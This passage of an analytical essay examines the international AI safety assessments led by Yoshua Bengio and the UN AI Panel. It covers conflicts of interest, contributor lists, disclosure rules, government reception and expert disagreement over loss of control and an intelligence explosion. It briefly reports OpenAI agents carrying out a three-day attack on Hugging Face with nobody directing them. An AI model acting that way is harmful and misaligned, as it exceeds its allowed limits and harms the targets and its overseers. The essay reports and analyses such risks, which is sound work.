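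The facts they supply support a stronger case. LawZero offers a safer alternative to ordinary AI agents, and donors have more reason to fund it if they think ordinary agents are dangerous. Bengio's reputation also depends partly on his warnings, such as the one he gave the UN Security Council in September 2026. Assessments that find serious danger could therefore bring his organisation money and improve his standing. He can influence the assessments by choosing who writes them and what they cover. Reviewers can correct errors in a finished draft but can do little about a missing chapter.

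His several roles also make agreement between the documents less informative. Suppose three panels each have a 20% chance of overstating some danger. If they work independently, the chance that all three overstate it is 0.8% (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If the same few people settle all three texts, that chance could be close to 20%.

The overlap between the 2025 Safety Report and the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI extends beyond Bengio. Hoda Heidari helped write the report, and India nominated Balaraman Ravindran to its Expert Advisory Panel. Both are now listed as members of the UN Panel. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's nominee to the same advisory panel, coordinates the UN Panel's secretariat. Mila says that several members of its community contributed to the UN Panel's July report. The overlap is small relative to the UN Panel's 40 members, so the two bodies are still separate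 sources, but a warning they share is not fully independent confirmation.

### The case that they do not

Bengio's defenders mostly point to his eminence and the formal rules. The British government gave its "unique relationship" with him as its first reason for hiring Mila. When UN Secretary-General António Guterres presented the 40 nominees to the UN Panel in February 2026, he said they would serve "independent of any government, company, or institution", according to the United Nations transcript. This describes the members' duty but isn't evidence that they have fulfilled it.

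The texts are better evidence. A chair who wanted to spread his own fears would probably not have approved the 2026 Safety Report's reassuring statements about jobs and the limits of current systems. Bengio has also been more restrained than some of his allies. The Straits Times reported that at a UN event in September he said the trouble with shouting about the risks is that other people can shout too, and called for a rational discussion that included the uncertainty.

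Bengio was warning publicly about AI in 2023. The January 2025 contributor list gives only his university and Mila as affiliations, and LawZero first appears beside his name in the 2026 list. LawZero's funding is therefore unlikely to explain his views. His financial interests are also mixed, since a grant that comes partly from OpenAI gives him a small reason to criticize OpenAI less.

The defence of the Safety Report's wording seems to me stronger than the criticism. It applies much less to the choice of writers and topics, where a chair's preferences are hardest to see, though the contributor lists give some evidence about the writers.

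### The Safety Report's contributors

Bengio's 2025 edition and the 2026 edition by Bengio and colleagues list each writer's affiliation. Sorting the affiliations takes some judgement, but the main change is clear.

| Writer's affiliation | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| University or academic research institute | 20 | 18 |
| Organisation specialising in AI safety, AI governance or the future course of AI | 6 | 10 |
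| Other think tank, non-profit or public agency | 3 | 3 |
| None ("independent") | 1 | 2 |
| AI company | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 30 | 33 |

The share of writers from specialist organisations, such as Apollo Research, SaferAI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, rose from a fifth in 2025 to nearly a third in 2026. The rise would be a little smaller if this row included Humane Intelligence, which tests AI systems for social harms, for 2025. Many people join such organisations because they are worried about advanced AI, so the 2026 team was probably somewhat more worried than the 2025 team. However, academics held six of the nine largest roles in 2026, and people from specialist organisations held only two. Affiliation is also only a rough guide to opinion, since some of the most worried researchers work at universities.

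The writers who left after 2025 included Emma Strubell, known for measuring language models' energy use, and Deborah Raji, known for exposing bias in facial recognition. The 2026 edition dropped the environment and bias as subjects. It is unclear from the lists whether these experts left because the team had narrowed the scope or for reasons of their own.

The sceptics Sayash Kapoor (a writer) and Arvind Narayanan (a senior adviser) could object to drafts of both editions. But they are close collaborators, so they represent one kind of scepticism. On the other side, the 24 senior advisers in 2026 included Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, who have all signed warnings about extreme risks. If the 33 writers resembled the AI researchers who answered the December 2024 survey, about eight would put the chance of extinction or a similar outcome at 1% or less, but nobody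 has published a count of the writers' views.

There is also no public evidence that prominent sceptics refused to take part. The lists name only contributors. Yann LeCun's absence from both could mean that he declined an invitation, that he never received one, or that the organisers ruled him out because he worked for Meta until late 2025. The last explanation is plausible. The 2025 edition states that one senior adviser, Pascale Fung, contributed before she joined Meta, which suggests the organisers did not want company employees in the role. They could not apply such a policy to government nominees, and Japan chose Hiroaki Kitano of Sony.

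Companies commented on the drafts instead, and the number of industry reviewers rose from 14 to 18 between the two editions. OpenAI joined them in 2026, while Zhipu, the only Chinese AI developer among the reviewers in 2025, dropped out. An assessment of AI companies needs this check because the companies know things about their models that no outsider does, but they also have an interest in how the text describes those models. The edition includes neither the reviewers' comments nor the writers' replies, so readers cannot tell whether Google DeepMind, for example, asked for a factual correction or more favourable wording.

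Review by civil society groups was less independent than it appears from the list. Five of the 30 groups that reviewed the 2026 draft also employed one of its writers: the Alan Turing Institute, the Carnegie Endowment, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and SaferAI. Each group presumably had someone other than the writer review the draft, and colleagues can be harsh critics. But reviewers would catch more mistakes if more of them came from groups that think the assessment overstates the danger.

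The shared secretariat has a similar weakness. The 2026 list includes nine people from the UK AI Security Institute and five from Mila, up from eight and two a year earlier. The Institute belongs to a government department and exists to study dangerous AI, so alarming findings tend to strengthen the case for its budget. The secretariat runs the process but has no formal power over the text. Its influence is hard to assess from outside, and I worry less about it than about the choice of writers.

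### The UN Panel's donors and members

The UN Panel began without secure funding. The General Assembly had told Secretary-General Guterres to support it from existing resources. In February 2026 a journalist reminded him that the UN expected to run out of money in July, the month the Panel's first report was due. Guterres replied that he had no doubt somebody would pay for a purpose of global interest.

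According to Tucker and colleagues, the Panel names as donors the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, which they describe as rooted in technology-sector wealth. The Panel does not disclose how much each donor gave, how much of that was money rather than services, or what conditions were attached. It has not published its members' declarations of interests either. Tucker and colleagues stress that none of this is evidence that donors control the Panel, but they find it awkward that a body that warns about the concentration of AI power depends on three rich countries and a fund built on technology money.

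Members' employers raise a separate concern. According to Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, four of the 40 have their main jobs at large American technology companies. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) names two of them, Joelle Barral of Google DeepMind and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft. Barral raises the same kind of concern as Bengio, but in the opposite direction, because her public warning against investing in fear also suits her employer. She may well be right, and it would be inconsistent to discount her opinion because of her job while taking Bengio's at face value.

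Governments all wanted to protect the Panel from technology companies but disagreed about how much influence governments should have over it. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes that developing countries wanted governments to give the Panel some guidance on administration and to play a larger part in nominating experts. Richer countries fiercely opposed any means for governments to influence it. Because UN agencies compete for money and mandates, governments were also unwilling to let the UN's digital technology office run the secretariat, and wanted the secretariat to draw on several agencies. Guterres brought in staff from UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union, but he put the secretariat under Gill, the head of the digital technology office, and Tucker and colleagues describe it as part of that office.

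The sharpest accusation came on 25 September 2026, four days after the Panel's brief on the OpenAI agents. Ahmed (2026) claimed in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the Panel has close ties to donors who financed the AI companies it had assessed. UN documents confirm only part of the background. The Panel acknowledges a donor whose money came from the technology industry, and candidates for membership had to disclose conflicts of interest. Without published declarations, outsiders cannot confirm or rule out a particular member's links to a particular funder.

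The word "conflicts" in that headline could also refer either to conflicts the UN had already addressed or to ones nobody had dealt with. Kahl describes a process in which the UN assessed candidates' declarations before nominating them and, where necessary, agreed on remedies such as standing aside from a decision. If the UN was acknowledging conflicts handled this way, it was describing a safeguard that had worked. If not, governments need to know whose conflicts they are and which findings they affect. Publishing the declarations would settle the matter faster than an exchange of statements.

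A panel can also take on a company's bias through the evidence it uses. Tucker and colleagues point out that the Panel warns against relying on developers' safety tests of their own systems, yet its claims about what AI can do depend heavily on benchmark scores and forecasts from developers or groups close to them. Even 40 members with no financial interests would have this problem, because the companies have the best access to the newest models.

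### What other bodies make experts disclose

Tucker and colleagues compare three international bodies with long experience of such conflicts.

| Body | How it handles experts' interests |
|---|---|
| European Medicines Agency | Puts each expert's disclosure form in a searchable public database |
| World Health Organization | Discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports |
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Collects individual disclosures in confidence, for a standing committee to review |
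| UN Panel on AI | Collected declarations before nomination, but has not published them |
| Safety Report | Prints contributors' affiliations, but no declarations of interests |

They want the UN Panel to follow the European Medicines Agency, and to add a standing committee and rules on when a member must stand aside. A public database like the agency's has clear advantages for AI, because experts may hold shares in AI companies, depend on grants from people who invested in those companies, or hope to work for one, and readers can't learn any of this from an affiliation. A confidential system like the IPCC's protects privacy better and may attract experts who dislike publicity. But it depends on people trusting the committee, and the UN Panel has had less than a year to earn trust.

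The bodies also differ in who writes their conflict-of-interest rules. IPCC member governments decide its policy in a plenary session. Oweke explains that the UN Panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs must write and then apply the rules, with no guidance from governments or the founding resolution. Bengio and Ressa are thus helping to write rules that will bind them. Letting governments write the rules instead would give ministers some of the influence that richer countries fought to keep out.

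No disclosure rule would resolve every objection to Bengio's position. Standing aside works well for a narrow financial interest. Barral could leave the room while the others discussed a Google model, and Bengio could do the same if a UN report assessed LawZero's work. But if Bengio had to stand aside wherever he held a strong opinion, he would miss every discussion of loss of control, and under the same rule so would most people who know the subject. His opinions are already public, so disclosing them again would achieve nothing. The remedy for strong opinions is to give equally well-informed opponents a real part in the drafting and to publish the reasons for rejecting their objections.

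The British arrangements fall short in a different way. Officials prepared an assessment of conflicts for the £720,000 contract, as the law requires. When a member of the House of Lords asked to see it or a summary, a minister replied that the law requires only confirmation that it exists. Kahl's main complaint is that such checks cover one decision at a time. A procurement official checks the contract with Mila, and somebody else checks the grant to LawZero, but nobody has to consider the contract, the grant and the chair's power to choose the writers together. He suggests each institution should consider an expert's other roles where they affect the job it is giving the expert. This would cost little, and it would not require Britain to audit appointments at the UN.

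### Whether the name on the cover matters

Politicians use Bengio's name to vouch for the Safety Report. On the day the 2026 edition came out, Lord Tarassenko told the House of Lords that 100 experts from 30 countries had guided it and that its chair was one of the three so-called godfathers of AI (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Officials also use one appointment to justify another. Kahl notes that when Britain announced Bengio as chair, it presented his seat on a UN advisory board as one of his credentials. Kahl compares this to what the sociologist Robert Merton called the Matthew effect, in which people who already have recognition attract more of it. An outsider cannot tell whether each body judged Bengio independently or the later ones relied on the earlier ones.

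A speech in Parliament shows that a politician expected Bengio's name to impress his colleagues, but not whether it did, or whether Bengio's campaigning puts other readers off. Both effects are plausible and they could cancel out, since an official who already fears AI may trust the report more because of its chair, and one who thinks those fears are exaggerated may trust it less. Researchers could measure this by giving officials the same chapter under different names, or with and without a note about the chair's other roles. Nobody appears to have done so with these assessments, so claims about how much Bengio adds to or takes away from the report's credibility are guesses.

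## How governments received the assessments

Government responses to an assessment can range from polite acknowledgement to new laws, and readers can easily mistake one for the other. The press release for the 2026 Safety Report, which AAP carried, described the report as "backed by" a panel of nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. A reader could take this to mean that some 30 governments agreed with the text, when each had only nominated someone to comment on it.

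### A ladder of reception

The possible responses form a ladder, on which each rung takes more commitment than the one below.

| Rung | What the government does | Clearest case |
|---|---|---|
| Nominating | Names an expert to comment on drafts | 29 countries, for the 2026 Safety Report |
| Noting | Mentions publicly that the assessment exists | Australia's web page on the 2026 edition |
| Endorsing | Vouches for the assessment as sound evidence | A British minister's statement on the 2026 edition |
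| Citing | Gives a finding as a reason for a law, a rule or official advice | Australia's web page, loosely |
| Changing policy | Does something it would not have done otherwise | None firmly established |

A government's silence about an assessment doesn't prove that the assessment had no effect. An official who read a draft might change a policy because of it and never cite it. Haas thought that experts often gain influence this way, through people in ministries who have absorbed the experts' account of a problem.

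A government can cite an assessment without having been influenced by it. For example, a ministry might order companies to label AI-generated images and quote the Safety Report on fake pornography in its reasons. If the minister had promised the rule two years earlier, the report only supported a decision already made. It would be much better evidence of influence if a draft law changed after the report came out and minutes showed officials crediting the report for the change. Even then, officials could have taken every finding from the original studies, so the most an assessment can add is a trusted judgement about which studies matter.

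### Paris, February 2025

France and India chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, less than two weeks after Bengio's team published the report's first full edition. The summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) does not mention the report, which the Bletchley governments had commissioned. It acknowledges work on AI by the UN, UNESCO, the African Union, the OECD, the Council of Europe, the EU, the G7 and the G20, and praises the Bletchley and Seoul summits as "essential" to cooperation on AI safety. It also reaffirms the signatories' commitment to the UN Panel, even though the panel then had no members and no founding resolution.

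The statement probably left out the report because of the summit's subject. The signatories listed six priorities, including access to AI, innovation, jobs and the environment. Safety got one adjective in that list and a short paragraph near the end of the statement, so a report about dangers had no obvious place there. The drafters also had little time. The Council of the EU's *End of written procedure* (2025) records that member states began voting on 5 February on whether to endorse the statement and finished the next day, all in favour. Lack of time is probably a weaker explanation, though, because nominees from about 30 governments had already seen a full draft of the report, and a reference to it would have taken one line.

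About 60 national governments signed the statement, including China's, according to the Law Gazette. Britain and the United States declined, apparently for opposite reasons. Twycross (2025), a British minister, wrote in a letter to a member of the House of Lords that her government agreed with much of the text but found too little "practical clarity on global governance" and thought it did not sufficiently address the harder questions about national security. Downing Street said that the statement did not reflect its position on "opportunity and security", and denied that it was following the Americans, according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025). Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, said it was difficult to pinpoint what in the statement the government disagreed with (BBC's *UK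 and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*).

Britain almost certainly did not decline to sign because it rejected the Safety Report, which it had commissioned and was helping to run. If anything, it wanted more about security at the summit. The list of signatories therefore does not show which governments accepted the report's findings.

The United States gave no official reasons, but Vice-President JD Vance made the administration's attitude clear at the summit. The Washington Examiner's *JD Vance praises AI as ‘most promising’ technology seen ‘in generations’* reports that he said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. According to the transcript in The Spectator's *Read*, he said that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". He also warned against an overly precautionary approach to regulation. These remarks are about priorities,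 so a politician could make them and still accept every finding in the Safety Report.

### The missing American name

The 2025 edition named the US Department of Commerce among the government bodies that supported it. Bengio's team finished that text in December 2024, while Joe Biden was still president. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues thank 29 nominating countries, which do not include the United States. When the edition came out, Bengio confirmed that the US government had commented on earlier drafts but declined to put its name to the final version. The Commerce Department did not answer a journalist's questions about the decision.

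The administration may have disliked the findings, or it may have been withdrawing from international projects in general, as it had just done with the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization. Its actions at the next summit suggest that withdrawal is not the whole explanation.

India hosted that summit in New Delhi two weeks after the 2026 edition appeared. Eighty-seven countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund endorsed its declaration on sharing the benefits of AI (AI Impact Summit, 2026). The countries included the United States, Britain, China, Russia, Iran and Israel. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* calls the American endorsement noteworthy, because the same administration had refused to sign in Paris.

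The Delhi text included only voluntary initiatives and no concrete commitments, as Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) notes. The words "safety" and "risk" do not appear in it. The governments wrote instead about "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI and acknowledged that a deeper understanding of "potential security aspects" remained important.

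The governments' summit declaration does not mention the Safety Report or the UN Panel, although it uses the phrase "take note" six times, including for a playbook on training workers and a platform for linking scientific institutions. Noting a document commits a government to almost nothing, so the omission of a report meant to inform the summit is telling. Delegates may still have used the report in their discussions. If an early draft mentioned it, negotiators had removed the reference by 10 February, because the revised draft in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) has none.

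Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House's science and technology office, led the American delegation and told the audience, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Kratsios 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He complained that the UN's Global Dialogue maintained "a general atmosphere of fear". He also argued that a focus on safety and "speculative risks" protects established companies from competition and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. Guterres announced on the same day that the UN Panel had been formed, according to an AFP report in TheNigeriaLawyer.

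Kratsios objected to international bodies setting rules for AI, but not to all rules. He said that governments need policies that earn the public's trust, and that his own was working on a national framework to protect children, workers and intellectual property. His objection to international rules is a poor reason for refusing to back the Safety Report, because the report reviews evidence and sets no rules. His dislike of "speculative risks" would explain the refusal better, though it applies to only part of the report. The chance of losing control of AI is speculative, but Bengio's team also covered deepfakes and cyberattacks that had already happened. The administration may also have objected to particular findings, but its comments on the drafts are not public.

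The refusal was largely symbolic, because governments do not approve the text and American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic still reviewed it. But the country with most of the leading AI developers no longer gives even the lowest level of support, which requires almost nothing of a government.

### Uses in law and guidance

Britain is clearly among the governments that endorsed the report. On the day the 2026 edition came out, its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the report helped to ensure "a strong scientific evidence-base to take the right decisions today", but he did not name a decision. The report cannot have led to the most obvious candidate for a resulting British policy, the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, because the institute supplied the secretariat for the first edition.

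Australia has gone slightly further by drawing a small policy conclusion from the 2026 edition by Bengio and colleagues. Its Department of Industry, Science and Resources summarises the report on a web page and names the Australian nominee, Liming Zhu of the national science agency. The department notes that the report makes no specific policy recommendations, but adds that uncertainty about the pace of AI "highlights a further need" for developers, researchers and policymakers to manage the risks properly. This is general advice, and most officials would have given it without the report.

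In Kenya, the 2026 edition was launched at Daystar University. The Standard, a national newspaper, covered it at length, including the evidence dilemma and the estimate that AI use remains below 10% in much of Africa. The article brought the report to readers it might not otherwise have reached, possibly including Kenyan officials. But press coverage is not a government response, so it doesn't show how Kenya's government received the report.

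China had a nominee on the 2026 panel and endorsed both summit texts. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research body, launched an initiative to pool methods for evaluating AI models. The Safety Report describes serious gaps in this field. It is possible but not especially likely that the report influenced the initiative, since any country with a large AI industry needs good ways to test models.

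The EU adopted its main AI law in 2024, before the first full edition came out. Its most visible change since then has been an amendment, completed in the summer of 2026, that postponed the duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, by 16 months. Rules on transparency still took effect in August. A main worry about high-risk uses is bias, which the 2026 edition no longer covered, so it would be unfair to describe the delay as a choice to wait despite warnings in two reports about the dangers of waiting.

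The United States declined to endorse the report but later acted on some of the risks it describes. Four months later, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. It set up a classified process for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models", and a voluntary scheme under which developers give the government access up to 30 days before release. In May, the government's AI standards centre had already agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release. Officials could have learned about those risks from the companies, their own security agencies or the drafts of the report they had commented on.

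These six cases show endorsement at most, plus one loose citation. Firmer citations may well exist, but finding them would require searching the laws and guidance of about thirty countries in their own languages. Even many such citations would not show whether any government had acted differently because of the report.

### The Geneva dialogue

The UN Panel had an advantage over the Safety Report because the General Assembly had also created a meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments would discuss the Panel's work. The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and the Panel presented its preliminary report to the full meeting. According to Tanner and colleagues, it was the first international forum on AI in which all 193 UN members took part alongside companies, researchers and civil society.

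Governments came to the meeting mainly for help with capacity-building, meaning the skills, computers and institutions a country needs to use AI. In six months of consultations beforehand, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions, they were the only group to rank it first. Most other groups put safety first. A government that worries about falling behind will naturally read a report on AI differently from one that worries about losing control of it.

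The EU gave the Panel the clearest support. Roberto Viola, a senior official at the European Commission, stressed the need for a credible and independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. His remarks endorsed the Panel's purpose more than its findings. The United States sent Katie Strickland, an adviser from Kratsios's office, who spoke about adopting AI, economic growth and protecting liberty. Kratsios had criticised the Dialogue by name five months earlier, yet his office still took part, at a junior level.

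Two weeks later, policy specialists discussed the summer's meetings under the Chatham House rule, which allows people to report what others said but not who said it. According to Tanner and colleagues' summary, participants thought that different international forums were converging on the same AI risks, including lost jobs, biological weapons and threats to personal autonomy. They partly credited the Safety Report and the UN Panel's report for this. Several also thought that the Panel had given the UN a way to talk about safety and security as well as capacity-building. Others found the Geneva discussion abstract and could not see where it would lead.

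These remarks are the most direct evidence that the assessments affected governments, but the evidence is weak. They are the impressions of anonymous seminar participants, some of whom may have helped with the reports or the meetings. The Panel published its report only five days before the Dialogue opened, and safety was already one of four themes on the agenda, so the report can't have put it there. The participants also described convergence on which risks belong on the list, not on how likely each one is.

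Participants also pointed out that the Panel's members serve for three years, but the General Assembly has authorised only one more Dialogue, in May 2027. Unless the Assembly authorises more, the Panel will still be writing reports after the meetings meant to receive them have ended.

Governments were also building other forums that summer. In June, the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement in Washington supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. If governments make their important decisions about AI in these groups, a warm reception for the Panel in Geneva may matter little.

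### September at the General Assembly

Guterres was the Panel's most enthusiastic supporter. At the launch on 1 July, he said that it would help the world separate "science from slop" and told governments "do not wait" (Gokmen (2026), in *UN chief urges countries to push for joint AI rules without delay*). In the press release, he urged all leaders to use the shared evidence "to act together, and without delay" (Xinhua (2026), in *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*). In September, a week before leaders gathered in New York, he called global coordination "indispensable" and asked for a shared understanding of when powerful systems need stronger safeguards (dpa-AFX (2026), in *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI*).

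This is a strong endorsement, but Guterres speaks for the organisation that set up the Panel and cannot commit any government. He also went further than the Panel's members, who had set out the evidence dilemma without recommending a policy. He took a side by telling governments that the Panel's message included the growing harm from waiting. A government that would rather wait now has a reason to see the Panel as part of his campaign for action.

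On Monday 21 September, a group of countries issued a declaration in New York that AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control. President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway started the initiative. Enikos' *AI*, a Greek report based on Politico's coverage, lists the main demands. Companies should have to test advanced models before release and let qualified independent evaluators examine them. Governments should coordinate their standards, report serious incidents to each other and consider creating an international body to oversee AI. The declaration does not call for a pause or slowdown.

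News organisations reported different numbers of signatories. Politico counted 22 countries, The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) counted 21, and Al Jazeera counted 20 plus the EU, according to Pajhwok Afghan News' *20 countries call for international body to oversee AI* (2026). None of them listed the United States or China. Britain, Italy and Poland had not signed that day either, according to DC News' Romanian report *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, although the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, supported the plan.

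The UN Panel published its brief on the OpenAI agents on the same Monday, as Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) reported. The incident itself explains the declaration more simply than the brief does. The governments used the attack on Hugging Face to justify their demands, and OpenAI and METR had both published detailed accounts of it in August. Diplomats could hardly have drafted a text and found some 20 signatories within hours of the brief's publication, although they may have seen the brief early or known the Panel's July report. The declaration is the boldest step a group of governments took on loss of control in this period, and they could have written it without any scientific assessment.

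American opposition applies much more directly to this declaration than to the Safety Report, because an international body that sets and enforces standards would be the kind of global governance that Kratsios had rejected. Stubb would prefer a UN agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. To allow for this opposition, he wanted to leave the form open so that nobody would reject the idea just because of its link to the UN. Støre hoped that the G7 and Britain's coming presidency of the G20 would take it up. Two days after the declaration, Euronews' *Leaders push for AI safeguards as Trump touts 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) described Trump as more interested in promoting the technology than in restraining it.

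Without the United States and China, the signatories control little of what they want to oversee. According to the Panel's July report, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%, which leaves about 10% for everyone else. But the signatories do have customers in their own markets, so they could make independent testing a condition of selling advanced models there, without needing permission from Washington or Beijing.

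## Whether the assessments narrowed the split or made it official

Hardly any government has made a policy change that can be traced to an assessment. The assessments could still have changed the debate among scientists, or given ministers a respectable reason to delay a decision.

### What would count

An argument among scientists can narrow because their positions move closer, as when one expert lowers her estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 25% to 15% and another raises his from 1% to 3%. It can also narrow because they move from a large question to a smaller one within it. The argument over biological weapons has moved this way, from what information models can provide to whether information is what a novice lacks. Or the two sides might agree on terms, so that they mean the same thing by "loss of control" and count the same events as examples of it, even if nobody changes an estimate.

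A split becomes official when a government text treats recorded disagreement as an established fact that justifies a decision. For example, a minister makes the split official if she tells parliament that she will fund more testing and postpone a law because the Safety Report found experts divided over loss of control. Another minister could do the same by citing the passage as a reason to regulate at once, since nobody can rule the danger out. A minister who only remarks that experts disagree does not make the split official, because she could have learned that from a newspaper.

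An assessment can narrow a split among experts and also make the remaining disagreement official. Even if scientists had moved closer together on biological weapons, a government could cite what they still dispute as its reason for not restricting sales of laboratory equipment.

### The sceptics and the authors of *AI 2027*

The best-documented case of opponents finding agreement involves Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who both contributed to the Safety Report, and the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who did not. In April 2025 the three forecasters and two colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses people. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) set out the contrary view in *AI as Normal Technology* the same month. They called their view a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and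 a prescription for how to treat the technology.

In November the two sceptics and the three forecasters joined Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who wrote the first draft, to publish 11 points of agreement in Asterisk. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* depends on the idea of "strong AGI", meaning AI that can learn, adapt and work on its own at least as well as the best humans, and do nearly everything they do, but faster and more cheaply.

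| Subject | What both sides accept | What they still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| The next few years | AI will behave like a normal technology until strong AGI exists, which will probably not be before 2029. | Whether strong AGI is likely within about ten years |
| Benchmarks | AI may match or beat human experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028. | How much high scores reveal about real jobs |
| Alignment | Nobody has solved it, and it should not be the only line of defence. | Whether other controls would hold against systems more capable than people |
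| Automated AI research | Rapid gains made in secret would be dangerous, and governments should watch for them. | Whether automation would produce such gains or stall for lack of real-world data |

The forecasters thus accept most of the sceptics' description of AI as it was in 2025, and some of their policy recommendations. All five want companies to be open about their safety measures, independent auditors to examine models during and after training, and governments to employ people who understand the industry. They also agree that current AI should not control critical systems on its own. But their predictions still differ. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years, while the forecasters think strong AGI will more likely than not arrive within ten.

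The text clearly shows a dispute shifting to a smaller question, but it is weak evidence that positions moved closer. It grew out of a two-day workshop in July 2025 at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American think tank. Participants looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find hardly any. Their views already overlapped before they met, so nobody had to be persuaded.

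The forecasters moved their dates slightly later in 2025. Between April and November, Kokotajlo moved his median date for strong AGI from 2028 to 2030, Larsen from 2031 to 2033, and Lifland from 2031 to 2035. They attributed the changes to events and to improvements in their forecasting model. The changes are small compared with the decades that separate them from the sceptics, and they set the new dates before the capability gains of 2026.

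Neither side claims to have compromised. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, led by Kokotajlo, calls its biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor "paradigmatic", because it expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years. The sceptics' newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, has a section on why a middle ground is hard to find.

Some of the shared forecasts already look doubtful, and they are ones closer to the sceptics' view. All five expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, and that it would be unable to work on its own for long periods until strong AGI arrived. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents carried on an attack for three days with nobody directing them, and by then AI systems had beaten human experts on at least one research problem in AI safety.

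One reader thanked the group for "removing ammunition" from people who treat a lack of agreement as a reason to abandon all caution. The text does make that argument harder to defend, because it shows that experts on both sides already support independent audits. A minister who wants to wait until experts agree about superintelligence has to explain why she is also delaying the audits.

### The paper on an intelligence explosion

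On 28 September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and 20 others, including scientists at leading AI companies, published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026). They use "intelligence explosion" to mean a speed-up that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. They say that preliminary evidence makes one possible and that governments should prepare, but they do not claim that one will happen.

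The mechanism is a loop in which AI systems do research that produces better AI systems, which then do more research. A company could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers on the computers it already has, whereas leading companies now employ a few thousand people. But new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Chan and colleagues compare these two forces using *r*, the returns to research effort. Progress fades if *r* is below 1, continues at the same pace if it is exactly 1, and accelerates if it is above 1. Earlier estimates of *r* for three branches of AI research ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

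Many obstacles could slow or prevent a software-driven explosion. Research needs computing power as well as researchers, and the limited data suggest that one is impossible if experiments need proportionally more computing power as the largest models grow, though nobody knows whether they do. Good training data may run short, some tasks may resist automation, and a single training run can take three months or more. In fields such as biology, progress may have to wait for slow and costly feedback from the real world.

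These are largely the sceptics' objections, put in measurable terms. Narayanan and Kapoor think that a lack of real-world data would hold back self-improving AI, and in this paper Hinton and Bengio accept that it might, at least outside fields where a machine can check its own answers. Chan and colleagues cite the sceptics' research on unreliable AI agents as evidence of the technology's weaknesses. They also name figures that would help settle the dispute, such as how companies divide research spending among staff, experiments and AI labour. The paper therefore narrows the dispute to a smaller question, which is more useful than whether AI will kill everyone because the companies have much of the data needed to answer it.

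The paper is much weaker evidence that anyone changed their mind. According to its reference list, seven of the 22 authors, including Hinton and Bengio, had already warned of extreme risks in an article in *Science* in May 2024. Six of the 22 contributed to the 2026 Safety Report. Neither Narayanan nor Kapoor is an author.

The company scientists are the more interesting signatories because the paper's proposals could work against their employers' interests. They include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic; and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer. All three signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). AI executives have signed warnings about extinction since 2023, but these scientists are asking governments to consider putting auditors inside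 companies like theirs and limiting how fast capabilities may grow.

Hinton wrote on 3 October that the idea of an intelligence explosion is old, but that many frontier researchers have only recently come to believe one could happen soon, as 董 reports in *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, an article on a Chinese financial news site. Hinton is well placed to notice a shift in opinion, though he also has a side in the argument. If worried researchers have become more worried while the sceptics have not changed their views, the split has widened.

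### LeCun and Marcus

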